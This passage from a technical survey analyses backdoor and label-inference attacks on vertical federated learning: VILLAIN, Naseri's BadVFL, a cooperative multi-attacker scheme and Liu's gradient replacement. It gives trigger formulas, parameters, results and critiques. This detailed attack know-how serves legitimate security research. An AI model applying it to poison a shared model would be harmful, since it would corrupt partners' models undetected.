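The classifier $H$ uses only the attacker's features, while the swap uses gradients, which also depend on the other parties' features and the true label. The dog with an aeroplane-like left half could rank highly under $H$, but its right half would still produce a large first gradient, revealing that it is not an aeroplane. This probably explains much of the gain in precision over methods that use only the attacker's embeddings.

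As the attacker accepts more samples, it no longer always sends the embedding of the one known example, but picks a replacement at random from the samples it has accepted with most confidence. The results then depend less on whether the original example was typical of its class, although a sample from another class wrongly included in this group would make the tests that used it unreliable.

The full attack slightly lowers accuracy on the main task. In one set of runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 79.3 per cent without an attack, 78.1 per cent with label inference alone and 77.7 per cent with the full attack. Most of the drop therefore came from the swapping during label inference rather than the trigger.

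### A trigger added to the embedding

For a sample that it has accepted, the attacker computes the normal embedding and adds a fixed pattern $E$ to it:

$$\hat{e} = e + E, \qquad E = M \otimes (\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = (+\delta, +\delta, -\delta, -\delta, \dots)$$

$M$ is a mask of ones and zeros that selects which elements of the embedding to change, and $\otimes$ means element-by-element multiplication. $\delta$ is the average standard deviation of the selected elements, which measures how much they normally vary from sample to sample. $\beta$ sets the strength of the trigger and is 0.4 by default, so the trigger moves each selected element by less than half of $\delta$.

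Each element changes only slightly, but the changes add up. Suppose the mask selects $m$ elements that vary independently, each with standard deviation $\delta$. A single unit in the top model can add the elements that the trigger raises and subtract the ones that it lowers. Without the trigger, this total has a standard deviation of $\delta\sqrt{m}$, because independent variations partly cancel out. The trigger moves the total by $\beta\delta m$, because its changes all push the same way. The shift is therefore $\beta\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations.

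With $\beta = 0.4$, this comes to 0.8 for 4 elements, 1.6 for 16 and 3.2 for all 64 elements in Bai and colleagues' embeddings. They report high success on every dataset when the trigger covers at least 16 elements, which fits this rough calculation. The exact figures would differ because the elements of a real embedding are correlated.

Bai and colleagues took the striped pattern from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), a clean-label attack that superimposes a wave on images. The wave forms visible stripes across neighbouring pixels in an image, but the elements of an embedding have no natural order, so the stripes themselves probably don't matter. The pattern raises some elements and lowers others, which leaves the average value of the embedding roughly unchanged.

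The mask selects the $m$ elements with the highest standard deviation. Bai and colleagues choose these because a change is less conspicuous where values already vary a lot, and because they consider these elements the most important in the vector. An element that is nearly the same for every sample can't help the top model tell classes apart, so the top model is unlikely to respond much to it. The attacker cannot inspect the top model, but it can calculate standard deviations from its own embeddings. Standard deviation is only an indirect guide to importance, since an element might vary with the brightness of a photograph and have nothing to do with its class.

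During training, the attacker varies the trigger from sample to sample in two ways:

- It leaves out a random selection of the trigger's elements. Bai and colleagues use a "dropout ratio" of 0.75 and describe the number of omitted elements as small, so the ratio is presumably the share that the attacker keeps.
- It multiplies the strength by a random number between 0.6 and 1.2.

The random variation is meant to prevent overfitting. If every poisoned embedding carried the same pattern, the top model could learn to respond only to that combination, or to a few of its elements. With variation, the model has to associate each part of the trigger with the target label. Bai and colleagues found that this helps when the trigger is large, but they advise limiting the variation when the trigger is small, because a small trigger is already hard for the model to learn.

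When the attacker later uses the backdoor, it sends the complete trigger at normal strength. If it kept 75 per cent of the elements in training, the complete trigger is about one and a half times as strong as the average version the model trained on. The extra strength should help, since *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* reports better results when the signal is stronger at test time than in training.

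The attacker also trains its bottom model faster than agreed before poisoning starts, then slows down during poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor became stable after five epochs of poisoning.

The trigger can also go in the attacker's raw data instead of the embedding. When Bai and colleagues tried this, a trigger of size 3 on CIFAR-10 succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, success rose from 42 per cent with a trigger of size 14 to 99 per cent with one of size 42. Xuan and colleagues reached only 46 per cent with a small white square on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The attacker's faster training in VILLAIN may account for part of that gap, but the two papers' networks and settings differ too much to be sure.

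### Separating the selection from the trigger

The main experiment combines four ways of selecting samples with two kinds of trigger. Two of the selection methods are the passive and active versions of model completion from Fu and colleagues. In the third, from *ExPLoit* (2021), the attacker adjusts a substitute top model and numerical guesses at the unknown labels until the substitute produces the same gradients as the real server. The fourth is VILLAIN's own swapping.

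The results below are for CIFAR-10 with two parties. Bai and colleagues report selection precision as "label inference accuracy". The third column is calculated with the earlier formula for $\Delta$, using ten classes of equal size.

| Selection method | Selection precision | Ideal gain in log-odds | Success, replacement trigger | Success, additive trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ExPLoit* | 19% | 0.7 | 8% | 17% |
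| Fu, passive | 68% | 3.0 | 14% | 79% |
| Fu, active | 76% | 3.4 | 14% | 85% |
| VILLAIN | 96% | 5.4 | 24% | 99% |

The last column is the closest the paper comes to a controlled test of selection, because the trigger is the same in each row. Success rises with precision, with the largest gain between 19 and 68 per cent precision. The increase from 79 to 85 per cent success may not be real, because results varied by 6 to 8 points between the five runs of each method.

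The rows differ in more than precision. If the attacker poisons 500 images, the trigger lands on 95 real target images at 19 per cent precision and on 480 at 96 per cent, so the more precise methods also deliver more useful poison. The methods may also favour easier or harder target images and spread their mistakes differently over the other classes. The active method changes how the attacker's bottom model trains, which could strengthen the backdoor by itself.

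The *ExPLoit* row is best read as an example of poor selection, not as a fair test of the method. Bai and colleagues suggest *ExPLoit* did badly because it assumes the attacker has all the features, and they gave it only half.

The success rates are also higher than the ideal gain would suggest. A gain of 3.0 should raise a test image's chance of the target label from 1 per cent to only about 16 per cent, yet the trigger succeeded on 79 per cent of test images at that level of precision. Two likely reasons are that the trigger is stronger in use than in training and that the top model relies more on an attacker that trains fast. Either would give the trigger more influence than its association with the target label in the training data justifies.

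The two trigger columns show that good selection alone isn't enough. With the replacement trigger, raising precision from 68 to 96 per cent increases the attack's success rate by only 10 points, to 24 per cent. The additive trigger produces a fairly strong attack even with mediocre selection.

The experiment can't show whether adding a pattern works better than overwriting values, because the two triggers also differ in other ways. The replacement trigger is the fixed sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, 1. It covers five elements, fewer than the 16 that VILLAIN's own trigger needs for consistently high success. Its values don't scale with the embedding, so it could be strong for one network and weak for another. Bai and colleagues also applied the random variation only to the additive trigger. The increase from 24 to 99 per cent is therefore the combined effect of addition, size, scaling, placement and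 variation.

The replacement trigger does much better on some other datasets. With VILLAIN's selection, it reached 97 per cent success on MNIST and 92 per cent on the Give-Me-Some-Credit loan records. The precision an attack needs also varies. On the loan records, the additive trigger reached 100 per cent success with a precision of only 78 per cent.

A separate test changed how the server combines embeddings. Adding the two parties' embeddings, instead of joining them end to end, gave a precision of almost 100 per cent on CIFAR-10 and a success rate of 95 per cent. Taking the smaller of the two values for each element gave a precision of 99 per cent but a success rate of only 83 per cent. The attacker still chose nearly all its samples correctly, but the server discards any value that the trigger raises above the other party's, so part of the trigger never reached the top model.

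### Poison rate and number of parties

Bai and colleagues tested VILLAIN on all six datasets at poison rates of 0.5, 2, 3 and 5 per cent, as well as the default 1 per cent. Success generally rose with the rate, and they report that the attack still works at 0.5 per cent.

These rates are shares of all the embeddings the attacker submits during training, so they could involve more of the target class than they seem to. If an attacker on CIFAR-10 poisoned only during the second half of training, an overall rate of 1 per cent would mean a trigger on 1,000 of the 5,000 target images in each pass, and a rate of 5 per cent would mean a trigger on all of them.

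The number of parties makes a bigger difference. Bai and colleagues divided the features equally and made the middle party the attacker. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Parties | Attacker's share of the input | Selection precision | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 96% | 99% | 77% |
| 4 | 25% | 91% | 99% | 69% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 72% | 66% | 69% |
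| 16 | 6.25% | 65% | 24% | 67% |

Precision falls because swapping the attacker's embedding has less effect when there are more parties. In the two-class example, the dog's total log-odds of 6 can be divided equally among more parties. Replacing the attacker's part with an aeroplane's embedding then enlarges the gradient about 200 times with two parties, 19 times with four, 4.4 times with eight and 2.1 times with sixteen. A threshold of 10 would reject the dog with four parties but accept it with eight. The measured precision also drops most between four and eight parties, though a real attacker could choose a different threshold and could also use $H$.

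However, lower precision explains only a small part of the drop in success. With two parties, the passive method of Fu and colleagues had a precision of 68 per cent, and the attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time. VILLAIN had a similar precision of 65 per cent with sixteen parties but succeeded only 24 per cent of the time. The selection methods differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the attacker's main problem seems to be that the other fifteen parties' embeddings still point to the correct class.

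Success also fell on other datasets as the number of parties rose from two to sixteen, from 100 to 87 per cent on MNIST and from 93 to 37 per cent on ImageNette. On a simulated financial dataset with ten classes, it was still 69 per cent with sixteen parties. Bai and colleagues argue that vertical learning usually involves only a few companies. If so, the top rows of the table are the relevant ones.

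Cho and colleagues' reimplementation gives some independent support for the four-party result. On CIFAR-10 their label inference was 89 per cent accurate and the attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent in the original. Their poisoning budget of 10 per cent must be a share of the target class, or about 500 images, because they also tested budgets of up to 90 per cent. But their trigger had a magnitude of 3, much stronger than the 0.4 Bai and colleagues used, so the two results don't come from quite the same attack.

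Cho and colleagues also tested an attacker who already knew every training label, and who succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time. That attacker also poisoned five times as many samples and started after 5 epochs instead of 20, so the improvement can't be credited to the labels alone. In the 2026 retest by Zhao and colleagues, which used the same set-up for all attacks, VILLAIN scored 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, no more than a trigger with no effect would score on average.

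## Naseri's BadVFL: a small labelled dataset and a saliency map

In Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL, the attacker has a small labelled dataset and uses it to guess labels without sending anything false, whereas VILLAIN starts from one known sample and tests the others by sending false embeddings. The BadVFL attacker behaves like an honest party for the first part of training, then picks two classes, works out where in each image a small trigger will have the most effect, and starts poisoning. Xuan and colleagues also gave the name BadVFL to a different attack, which infers labels by comparing gradients.

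### Guessing labels from a few examples

The attacker needs 40 labelled images for CIFAR-10, or four per class. Naseri and colleagues also used 40 for CINIC-10, a larger collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used 400 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 100 labelled records for Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks. Each labelled set is less than 1 per cent the size of the training data.

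The attacker runs the labelled samples through its bottom model and trains a classifier $\hat h$ to predict the label from the embedding. It then applies $\hat h$ to its embeddings of all the training samples. The method resembles Fu and colleagues' model completion, and $\hat h$ substitutes for the server's top model but takes only the attacker's embedding as input.

Labelled samples are easier for an attacker to get for some tasks than for others. Anyone can collect and label photographs of dogs, but a shopping platform that wants labelled credit records would have to find out which of its customers had defaulted.

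The attacker uses the guessed labels to choose a *source class*, whose samples it wants the model to misclassify, and a *target class*, which it wants the model to predict instead. BadVFL's trigger only has to work on samples from the source class, for example by making the model classify dogs as cats, while VILLAIN's is meant to work on samples of any class.

### Which samples carry the trigger

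Naseri and colleagues describe the poisoning in two conflicting ways. In their overview, the attacker replaces some of the source-class samples with copies that contain the trigger. A dog with the trigger would then keep the label "dog", and the top model would learn to associate the trigger with dogs, the opposite of what the attacker wants.

Their step-by-step algorithm avoids this problem:

1. The attacker copies the dog images and adds the trigger to the copies.
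2. It picks a share $p$ of the cat images at random.
3. When the server asks for the embeddings of those cats, the attacker computes them from the altered data instead.

The server pairs each of these embeddings with the label "cat", because the sample ID belongs to a cat. Naseri and colleagues again write that the attacker replaces target-class data when they discuss defences, so they almost certainly ran the version given in the algorithm.

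The attacker also trains its bottom model $B$ to bring two groups of embeddings closer together:

$$\min_{B} \sum_i \big\lVert B(x_i^{s} + \delta) - B(x_i^{t}) \big\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

Here $x_i^s$ is a source sample, $x_i^t$ is a target sample, $\delta$ is the trigger and $\epsilon$ limits its size. The sum is small when a dog with the trigger has nearly the same embedding as an ordinary cat. The top model receives only embeddings, so it would then have difficulty telling the two apart.

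On its own, this objective would be minimized if every image had the same embedding. The distance would be zero, but the attacker's embedding would carry no information. The attacker also keeps updating $B$ with the server's gradients, which counteract this collapse by pushing $B$ to separate the classes.

It is unclear whether the attacker replaces the cat images with the poisoned data or adds noise to them to make them resemble dogs with the trigger, because Naseri and colleagues describe both. Either way, the server receives an embedding close to that of a dog with the trigger, paired with the label "cat".

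The other party's features don't change, so the top model sees these combinations when each party holds half of the image:

| Sample | Attacker's half | Other half | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat in training | cat | cat | cat |
| Poisoned cat in training | dog with trigger | cat | cat |
| Dog at test time, with trigger | dog with trigger | dog | dog, but the attacker wants "cat" |

In the poisoned training sample, the attacker's half contains evidence for "dog", so the sample is harder to classify than an ordinary cat sample. The top model can reduce the error by learning that the trigger means "cat". Turner and colleagues made their poisoned images harder to classify for the same reason. But the other half still shows a cat, so the top model could also reduce the error by relying more on that half. At test time the other half shows a dog, and the backdoor works only if the trigger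 outweighs it.

The attacker needs to identify target samples more accurately than source samples. If it mistakes a horse for a dog and copies it, the trigger appears on a horse, but the poisoned sample is still labelled "cat". If it mistakes a horse for a cat and poisons that sample ID, the server trains the model to associate the trigger with "horse".

### Placing the trigger with a saliency map

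The trigger is a square of three by three or five by five pixels. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and high, so the attacker's half has 512 pixels. The larger square covers about 5 per cent of that half and could go in 336 places.

To choose among them, the attacker computes a saliency map, which records how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in each pixel. It uses its own classifier because it cannot see the server's loss:

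$$G(a,b) = \left| \frac{\partial\, \ell\big(\hat h(B(x)),\, y\big)}{\partial x(a,b)} \right|$$

Here, $x(a,b)$ is the pixel in row $a$ and column $b$, and $y$ is the label the attacker has inferred. The attacker computes these derivatives, which form a Jacobian, by backpropagating to the input. It then slides a window the size of the trigger across the image, averages $G$ inside the window at each position, and puts the trigger where the average is highest.

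A small change in a high-gradient area affects the classifier's output more than an equal change elsewhere. An input-space trigger has to pass through the bottom model to reach the top model, so placing the trigger in a high-gradient area should help. However, the gradient is only a rough guide, because it describes the effect of very small changes and the trigger is a large one.

Naseri and colleagues compared this method with random placement on CIFAR-10. The saliency map gave a success rate of 85 per cent, while random placement averaged 62 per cent over five runs with different random areas. Main-task accuracy was 77 per cent with the saliency map and 78 per cent with random placement.

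The comparison shows that placement matters, but a simpler rule might work just as well. Many of the random positions probably fell on background, such as the sky behind an aeroplane. A fixed position near the middle of the photograph would usually cover part of the object, but Naseri and colleagues didn't test one. The best position also differs from image to image, so an attacker using saliency has to repeat the search for each new sample it wants misclassified, which it can do because it keeps its bottom model and classifier.

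Enlarging the trigger from three by three pixels to five by five also raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 79 to 85 per cent, but it lowered main-task accuracy from 80 to 77 per cent. The Criteo records have no pixels, so the attacker set half of its numerical features to a fixed value outside their normal range. That trigger covers a much larger share of the attacker's input than the image trigger does, so the two results are hard to compare.

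### When to switch from guessing to poisoning

The attacker's label guesses improve as the bottom model trains, but waiting for better guesses leaves fewer rounds for poisoning. Naseri and colleagues trained for 100 rounds, which appear to be full passes through the data, and varied the round at which the attacker switched to poisoning. They poisoned 10 per cent of the target class.

| Round of the switch | Success, CIFAR-10 | Main-task accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-100 | Success, Criteo |
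|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 81% | 25% | 20% |
| 30 | 73% | 79% | 42% | 37% |
| 60 | 85% | 77% | 78% | 72% |
| 70 | 80% | 78% | 76% | 79% |
| 80 | 61% | 80% | 61% | 64% |
| 90 | 37% | 81% | 47% | 51% |

An attacker that switches to poisoning at round 10 has 90 rounds left but does badly, presumably because it often poisons the wrong samples. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that an attacker can learn little about labels from embeddings until the bottom model begins to extract useful features. The attacker cannot control how long this takes, since it depends partly on how hard the task is.

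An attacker that switches to poisoning at round 90 has better labels but few rounds left to poison, which is how Naseri and colleagues explain the drop in attack success. The top model's growing confidence may also contribute, since it leaves less error for the trigger to reduce. VILLAIN needed only five epochs of poisoning on CIFAR-10, though its attacker trained faster and used an embedding-space trigger.

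On CIFAR-10, any switch between rounds 30 and 70 gave a success rate of at least 73 per cent, so the timing matters less than the extremes suggest. On Criteo, a switch at round 40 gave only 45 per cent.

Naseri and colleagues timed the switch for when the joint model had reached about 70 per cent of its final test accuracy. A passive party can't see the model's current or final accuracy. It could set aside some of its labelled samples and check how well $\hat h$ classifies them, but with only 40 samples the estimate would be rough. Naseri and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has to choose the switching point during training, and they leave a better method to future work.

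### The cost of poisoning more samples

The poisoning budget $p$ is a share of the target class, so 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 means 500 images. Without an attack, main-task accuracy was 81 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 74 per cent on CIFAR-100.

| Share of the target class poisoned | Success, CIFAR-10 | Main-task accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-100 | Main-task accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
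| 1% | 61% | 81% | 47% | 73% |
| 5% | 72% | 80% | 64% | 71% |
| 10% | 85% | 77% | 78% | 70% |
| 50% | 93% | 70% | 84% | 60% |

Both success and damage rise with the budget, so an attacker that wants to go unnoticed would probably stay at or below 10 per cent. The server might not notice a loss of a few points without a clean run for comparison, but 11 or 14 points would be harder to miss.

Naseri and colleagues attribute the damage to confusion between the source class and the target class, whose embeddings the attack pushes together. On CIFAR-100, the attack must also harm other classes. Accuracy fell by four points with a 10 per cent budget and by 14 with a 50 per cent budget, but the source and target classes make up only 2 per cent of the test images, so getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by at most two points. The distance objective may harm the other classes by making the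 attacker's embeddings less informative in general.

With the smallest budget, 1 per cent of a class, the attack still succeeded a surprising 47 per cent of the time on CIFAR-100, where 1 per cent is five of a class's 500 training images. Some of that success might not come from the backdoor, because a five-by-five square in the most sensitive part of an image could cause errors even in a model trained without poison. Naseri and colleagues don't report how often the trigger works on such a model, which would have separated the two effects.

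Criteo has the same problem. It has two classes, and the clean model is right 71 per cent of the time, so about 29 per cent of its predictions are wrong. Ordinary mistakes could account for all of the 20 per cent success after a switch at round 10, but not for the later results of 70 per cent or more.

### Choosing classes that already look alike

In the experiments so far, Naseri and colleagues picked the source and target classes at random. The attacker can also look for a pair that is easy to confuse. It computes the average distance between the embeddings of the two classes,

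$$d(s,t) = \frac{1}{N_s N_t} \sum_{i=1}^{N_s} \sum_{j=1}^{N_t} \big\lVert B(x_i^s) - B(x_j^t) \big\rVert$$

where $N_s$ and $N_t$ are the numbers of samples it has assigned to each class. It does this for every pair, which means 45 pairs for ten classes and 4,950 for 100, and takes the closest. On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 this method picked dogs as the source and cats as the target. On CIFAR-100 it picked bees and beetles.

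| Dataset | Budget | Success, random pair | Success, closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 72% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 85% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 64% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 78% | 81% |
| CINIC-10 | 5% | 61% | 72% |
| CINIC-10 | 10% | 74% | 77% |

The gain is 11 to 14 points with the smaller budget and 3 or 4 with the larger one. On CIFAR-10, an attacker using the closest pair could halve its budget and lose one point of success compared with a random pair at the full budget. Main-task accuracy would also be higher, at 81 per cent instead of 77.

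Each "random" result comes from a single pair, such as aeroplanes and cars on CIFAR-10, so another random pair could give a different gain. Image classifiers also often mistake dogs for cats without any attack, so the closest pair starts with a higher error rate.

Choosing the classes mainly helps an attacker who doesn't care which mistake the model makes. An attacker who wants a bank to approve a bad loan needs one particular mistake, so can't choose the classes freely. Criteo has only two classes, so there is only one pair to use.

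When Zhao and colleagues retested this attack on CIFAR-10, it scored 15.5 per cent, but they averaged success over test samples of every true class, while the attack focuses on one source class. Suppose the trigger turned 85 per cent of dogs into cats and did nothing to the other classes, while the model recognised 77 per cent of the real cats. The average over ten classes would then be about 16 per cent. A score of 15.5 per cent could therefore come from an attack that works well on its source class or from one that hardly works at all.

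### Whether the attacker needs 60 per cent label accuracy

Naseri and colleagues conclude that the attacker must infer about 60 per cent of labels correctly for the backdoor to succeed. If this were a firm requirement, the attack would often be impossible. Liu, Xu and colleagues inferred only 43 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels by model completion, even when the attacker's bottom model contained most of the layers.

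But another experiment by Naseri and colleagues contradicts the 60 per cent figure. They gave the attacker labels for only some classes and unlabelled samples from the rest, then trained the attacker's classifier to mark everything outside the labelled classes as unrecognised.

| Dataset | Share of classes with labels | Overall label accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 55% | 85% |
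| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 34% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 41% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 32% | 75% |

The attack on CIFAR-10 worked almost as well when the attacker labelled only 34 per cent of samples correctly as when it had labels for every class. The attacker could recognise only four of the ten classes, but these included the source and target classes, and the attack doesn't need labels for the others. If every sample from the other six classes counted as an error, the attacker's overall accuracy could not exceed 40 per cent, so 34 per cent means that it correctly labelled about 85 per cent of the samples in the four classes it could recognise.

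The 60 per cent figure may still be a reasonable rule when the classifier is about equally accurate on every class, because overall accuracy then approximates accuracy on the source and target classes. The timing experiment doesn't establish the threshold, though, because switching later both improves the labels and shortens the poisoning. Finding the threshold would require keeping the number of poisoning rounds fixed and varying only the quality of the labels.

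The attacker needs examples of the source and target classes, but the same experiment shows that it can manage without labels for most of the others. This weakens one objection from Zhao and colleagues, who list BadVFL among the attacks that need labelled samples from every class or at least the number of classes. Their broader objection, that a passive party may not know what the task is, still applies.

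### More parties

Naseri and colleagues also tested the attack with four to ten parties, one of them dishonest, but they draw contradictory conclusions. They write in the section on these experiments that more participants do not reduce the success rate, but in their summary they write that the attack becomes less effective as the number of participants grows.

The results fit the summary better, since the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 77 per cent of the time with ten parties and 89 per cent with two. Both figures are for the closest pair of classes, but the attacker among ten parties could poison 20 per cent of the target class, twice the two-party budget, and had twice as many rounds of training. With equal budgets the gap would probably be wider. The attack still worked much better than VILLAIN, whose success rate fell to 66 per cent with only eight parties.

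It is unclear how much weight that comparison deserves. If ten parties split an image 32 pixels wide into equal strips, each strip is about three pixels wide, so a five-by-five trigger doesn't fit. The pieces may have had another shape, but Naseri and colleagues don't describe it. Their joint model also became more accurate as they added parties, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 rising from 81 per cent with two parties to 84 per cent with ten. They attribute this to the greater total length of the embeddings, though the longer training may also have helped.

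Both this attack and label inference in general take longer with more parties. Naseri and colleagues found that switching to poisoning later worked better as the number of parties grew, so with ten parties they switched at round 140 of 200. This fits Liu, Xu and colleagues' finding that each party's embedding contains less information about the label when there are more parties.

### Two attackers who compare guesses

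An attacker may also control several parties, or several dishonest parties may cooperate. In the multi-attacker version, each malicious party infers labels separately, and the parties then vote on each sample's label. They split the trigger among themselves and poison the same samples.

A vote can improve the selection considerably if the attackers make different mistakes. Suppose there are ten equal classes and each of two attackers labels 80 per cent of samples correctly, with its errors spread evenly over the other classes. A sample that one attacker assigns to the target class belongs there 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a sample that both assign to the target class belongs there more than 99 per cent of the time. They both identify only 64 per cent of the true target samples, but that is still far more than they need for a budget of 20 per cent. In practice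 their errors would overlap, because an unusual-looking cat is often hard to recognise from any part of the picture.

Naseri and colleagues tested two attackers among ten parties on CIFAR-10. They split the five-by-five trigger into pieces of five by three and five by two pixels, and the attackers shared one set of 40 labelled images. The attack success rate was 78 per cent, barely above the 77 per cent for a single attacker with the whole trigger. Main-task accuracy rose more, from 77.5 to 80.3 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the smaller change in each attacker's data.

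This result doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because adding the second attacker also doubled the share of the input that attackers controlled. The gain was oddly small given that advantage.

### A network of attackers

*Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by several cooperating clients. Its examples are wireless sensors and military drones captured by one enemy, rather than companies. In the main experiments, five of ten clients are attackers, and they infer all the labels before joint training begins. They therefore do this without gradients from the server, and adding noise to those gradients cannot make their guesses less accurate.

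The attackers form a network in which some pairs can communicate directly. They select the samples as follows:

1. Each attacker sends its features to its neighbours in the network and joins the features it receives to its own.
2. It trains a variational autoencoder on the combined features. This is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses a sample into a short vector $\mu$ with some random variation around it, and a decoder that rebuilds the sample.
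3. It trains a classifier on $\mu$ using the samples whose labels it knows, and lists the samples that the classifier confidently assigns to the target class.
4. The attacker with the most connections collects all the lists, counts the votes for each sample and sends the result back through the network.

The autoencoder alone has no reason to separate the target class from the others, so Lee and colleagues add a triplet loss:

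$$\max\big(d(a,p)^2 - d(a,n)^2 + \kappa,\ 0\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two $\mu$ vectors, $a$ and $p$ are two samples from the target class, and $n$ is a sample from another class. The loss is zero once the squared distance from $a$ to $n$ exceeds the squared distance from $a$ to $p$ by at least the margin $\kappa$. For each $a$, BadVFL uses the most distant $p$ and the nearest $n$, because the encoder improves most from training on these hard cases.

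On CIFAR-10 the attackers know 350 labels, 49 of them in the target class. Lee and colleagues concede that label inference on this dataset was not very accurate, which is unsurprising without a jointly trained bottom model. But the attackers need only 500 images, and they accept an image only if the classifier gives it at least a 99.85 per cent probability of being in the target class.

Lee and colleagues call the vote a simple majority, but their formula keeps a sample only if more than $\lceil |\mathcal{A}|/2 \rceil$ of the $|\mathcal{A}|$ attackers list it. With five attackers, a sample needs four votes, although three would be a simple majority.

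Once training begins, each attacker replaces its features for the chosen samples with artificial ones from its decoder and adds its part of the trigger, a bright rectangle with a dark cross. The artificial features resemble the target class but are harder to recognise than real ones, so the top model is more likely to rely on the trigger. The attackers can share one rectangle or each use a small one.

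Lee and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see how much each contributed. These are the average success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Part removed | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet loss | 93% | 76% |
| Artificial features, with a shared trigger | 98% | 12% |
| Vote, with separate small triggers | 99% | 34% |

The artificial features made the largest difference. Without them, the attackers still put the trigger on samples chosen by the same method, but the trigger appeared alongside real target-class features and the top model learned little about it. This is further evidence that choosing samples well is not enough for a clean-label attack.

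The vote probably helps mainly by making all five attackers poison the same samples. Lee and colleagues explain that without it each attacker poisons its own list, and many samples then carry only part of the trigger alongside unaltered features from the other attackers. Results without the vote varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 points around the average of 34 per cent. The vote probably does little to improve the labels, because by default the attackers are all connected to each other, so they see the same half of the image and are likely to make similar mistakes.

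On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that their attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for VILLAIN and 36 per cent for Xuan's BadVFL. They did not test Naseri and colleagues' attack. The comparison favours their method because the other two attacks are designed to start from one known sample instead of 350. Those two are also designed for a single attacker, so Lee and colleagues had to add voting and trigger splitting to them.

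Lee and colleagues tried two, four and eight attackers. Attacks generally succeeded more often with more attackers, even when the total area of the trigger stayed the same. If the number of clients stayed at ten, the attackers' share of the input rose from 20 to 80 per cent, which alone could explain the trend.

They also varied how well the attackers were connected, measured by *algebraic connectivity*, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian. The Laplacian is a matrix with each attacker's number of connections on the diagonal and −1 for each connected pair. Algebraic connectivity is zero if the network is in separate pieces. For ten attackers, it is about 0.1 if they form a line and 10 if every pair is connected.

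Success tended to rise with connectivity, because better-connected attackers see more of each sample. In a test with ten attackers among 20 clients, the attack's effect on the top model's gradients levelled off at a connectivity of about 1, so a fairly sparse network was enough. At a connectivity of 0.1, no sample received enough votes on MNIST or on the photographs of house numbers, so the attackers poisoned nothing.

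Lee and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the smallest expected squared gradient of the loss when the joint model trains under attack. If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, this bound approaches $2K\delta(\rho)$, where $K$ is the number of parties (the clients and the server) and $\delta(\rho)$ limits how much attackers with connectivity $\rho$ can disturb the gradients. The bound only limits the possible damage, although they read it as showing that the attack degrades training. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, main-task accuracy was about 59 per cent both with and without the attack.

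Having to exchange features would be a serious obstacle for companies. In the insurance example, the wearable maker and the health centre would have to give each other the records that privacy law keeps them from merging. An enemy that has captured several sensors does not face this obstacle, because it already holds all their data.

Attackers can also help each other without exchanging features if they share a target. Zhao and colleagues tested pairs of attackers on NUS-WIDE, using two classes and dividing the data among five parties. Two attackers with the same target succeeded substantially more often than one alone. When their targets differed, the two interfered with each other and succeeded much less often than a single attacker.

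## Replacing gradients or features: Liu's attack and Xuan's BadVFL

A passive party cannot change a sample's label, but it can train its own bottom model as if the label were different. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020) does this by updating the attacker's bottom model on triggered samples with a gradient taken from a known target sample. Xuan's BadVFL changes the features instead of the gradients. It finds samples in the target class, replaces the attacker's features in them with those of random samples, and adds the trigger.

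### Training on another sample's gradient

If the active party only adds up the class scores it receives, the attacker can read the true label from the gradient $p_k - y_k$ and change the gradient to match a false label. To make a dog count as an aeroplane, the attacker adds 1 to the "dog" entry and subtracts 1 from the "aeroplane" entry, which gives exactly the gradient that the active party would have returned if the label had been "aeroplane".

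A trainable top model prevents the attacker from reading labels this way. Liu, Yi and Chen therefore assume that the attacker knows one sample in the target class, and the attack copies that sample's gradient:

1. The attacker picks some samples, of any class, to carry the trigger.
2. When the known target sample comes up in a batch, the attacker stores the returned gradient $g_{\text{rec}}$.
3. When a triggered sample $i$ comes up, the attacker ignores the gradient it receives for that sample and uses $\gamma\, g_{\text{rec}}$ instead, where $\gamma$ is an amplification factor.
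4. It updates its bottom model with $J_i^{\top}(\gamma\, g_{\text{rec}})$, where $J_i$ records how the triggered sample's embedding changes with each parameter.

The stored gradient describes how to change an embedding so that the model predicts "aeroplane" more strongly. In step 4, the attacker applies that change to triggered samples, so the bottom model learns to produce embeddings that favour "aeroplane" when the trigger is present. The attacker does not need to know the triggered samples' true labels.

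A three-class example shows how closely this imitates a false label. Suppose the active party adds up scores, and the model gives a triggered dog probabilities of 0.05 for "aeroplane", 0.05 for "bird" and 0.90 for "dog". It gives the known aeroplane a probability of 0.90 for its true class, and $\gamma$ is 10. Training raises the scores whose gradient entries are negative and lowers those whose entries are positive.

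| Gradient applied to the triggered dog | Aeroplane | Bird | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gradient, with the label "dog" | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Gradient for the false label "aeroplane" | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
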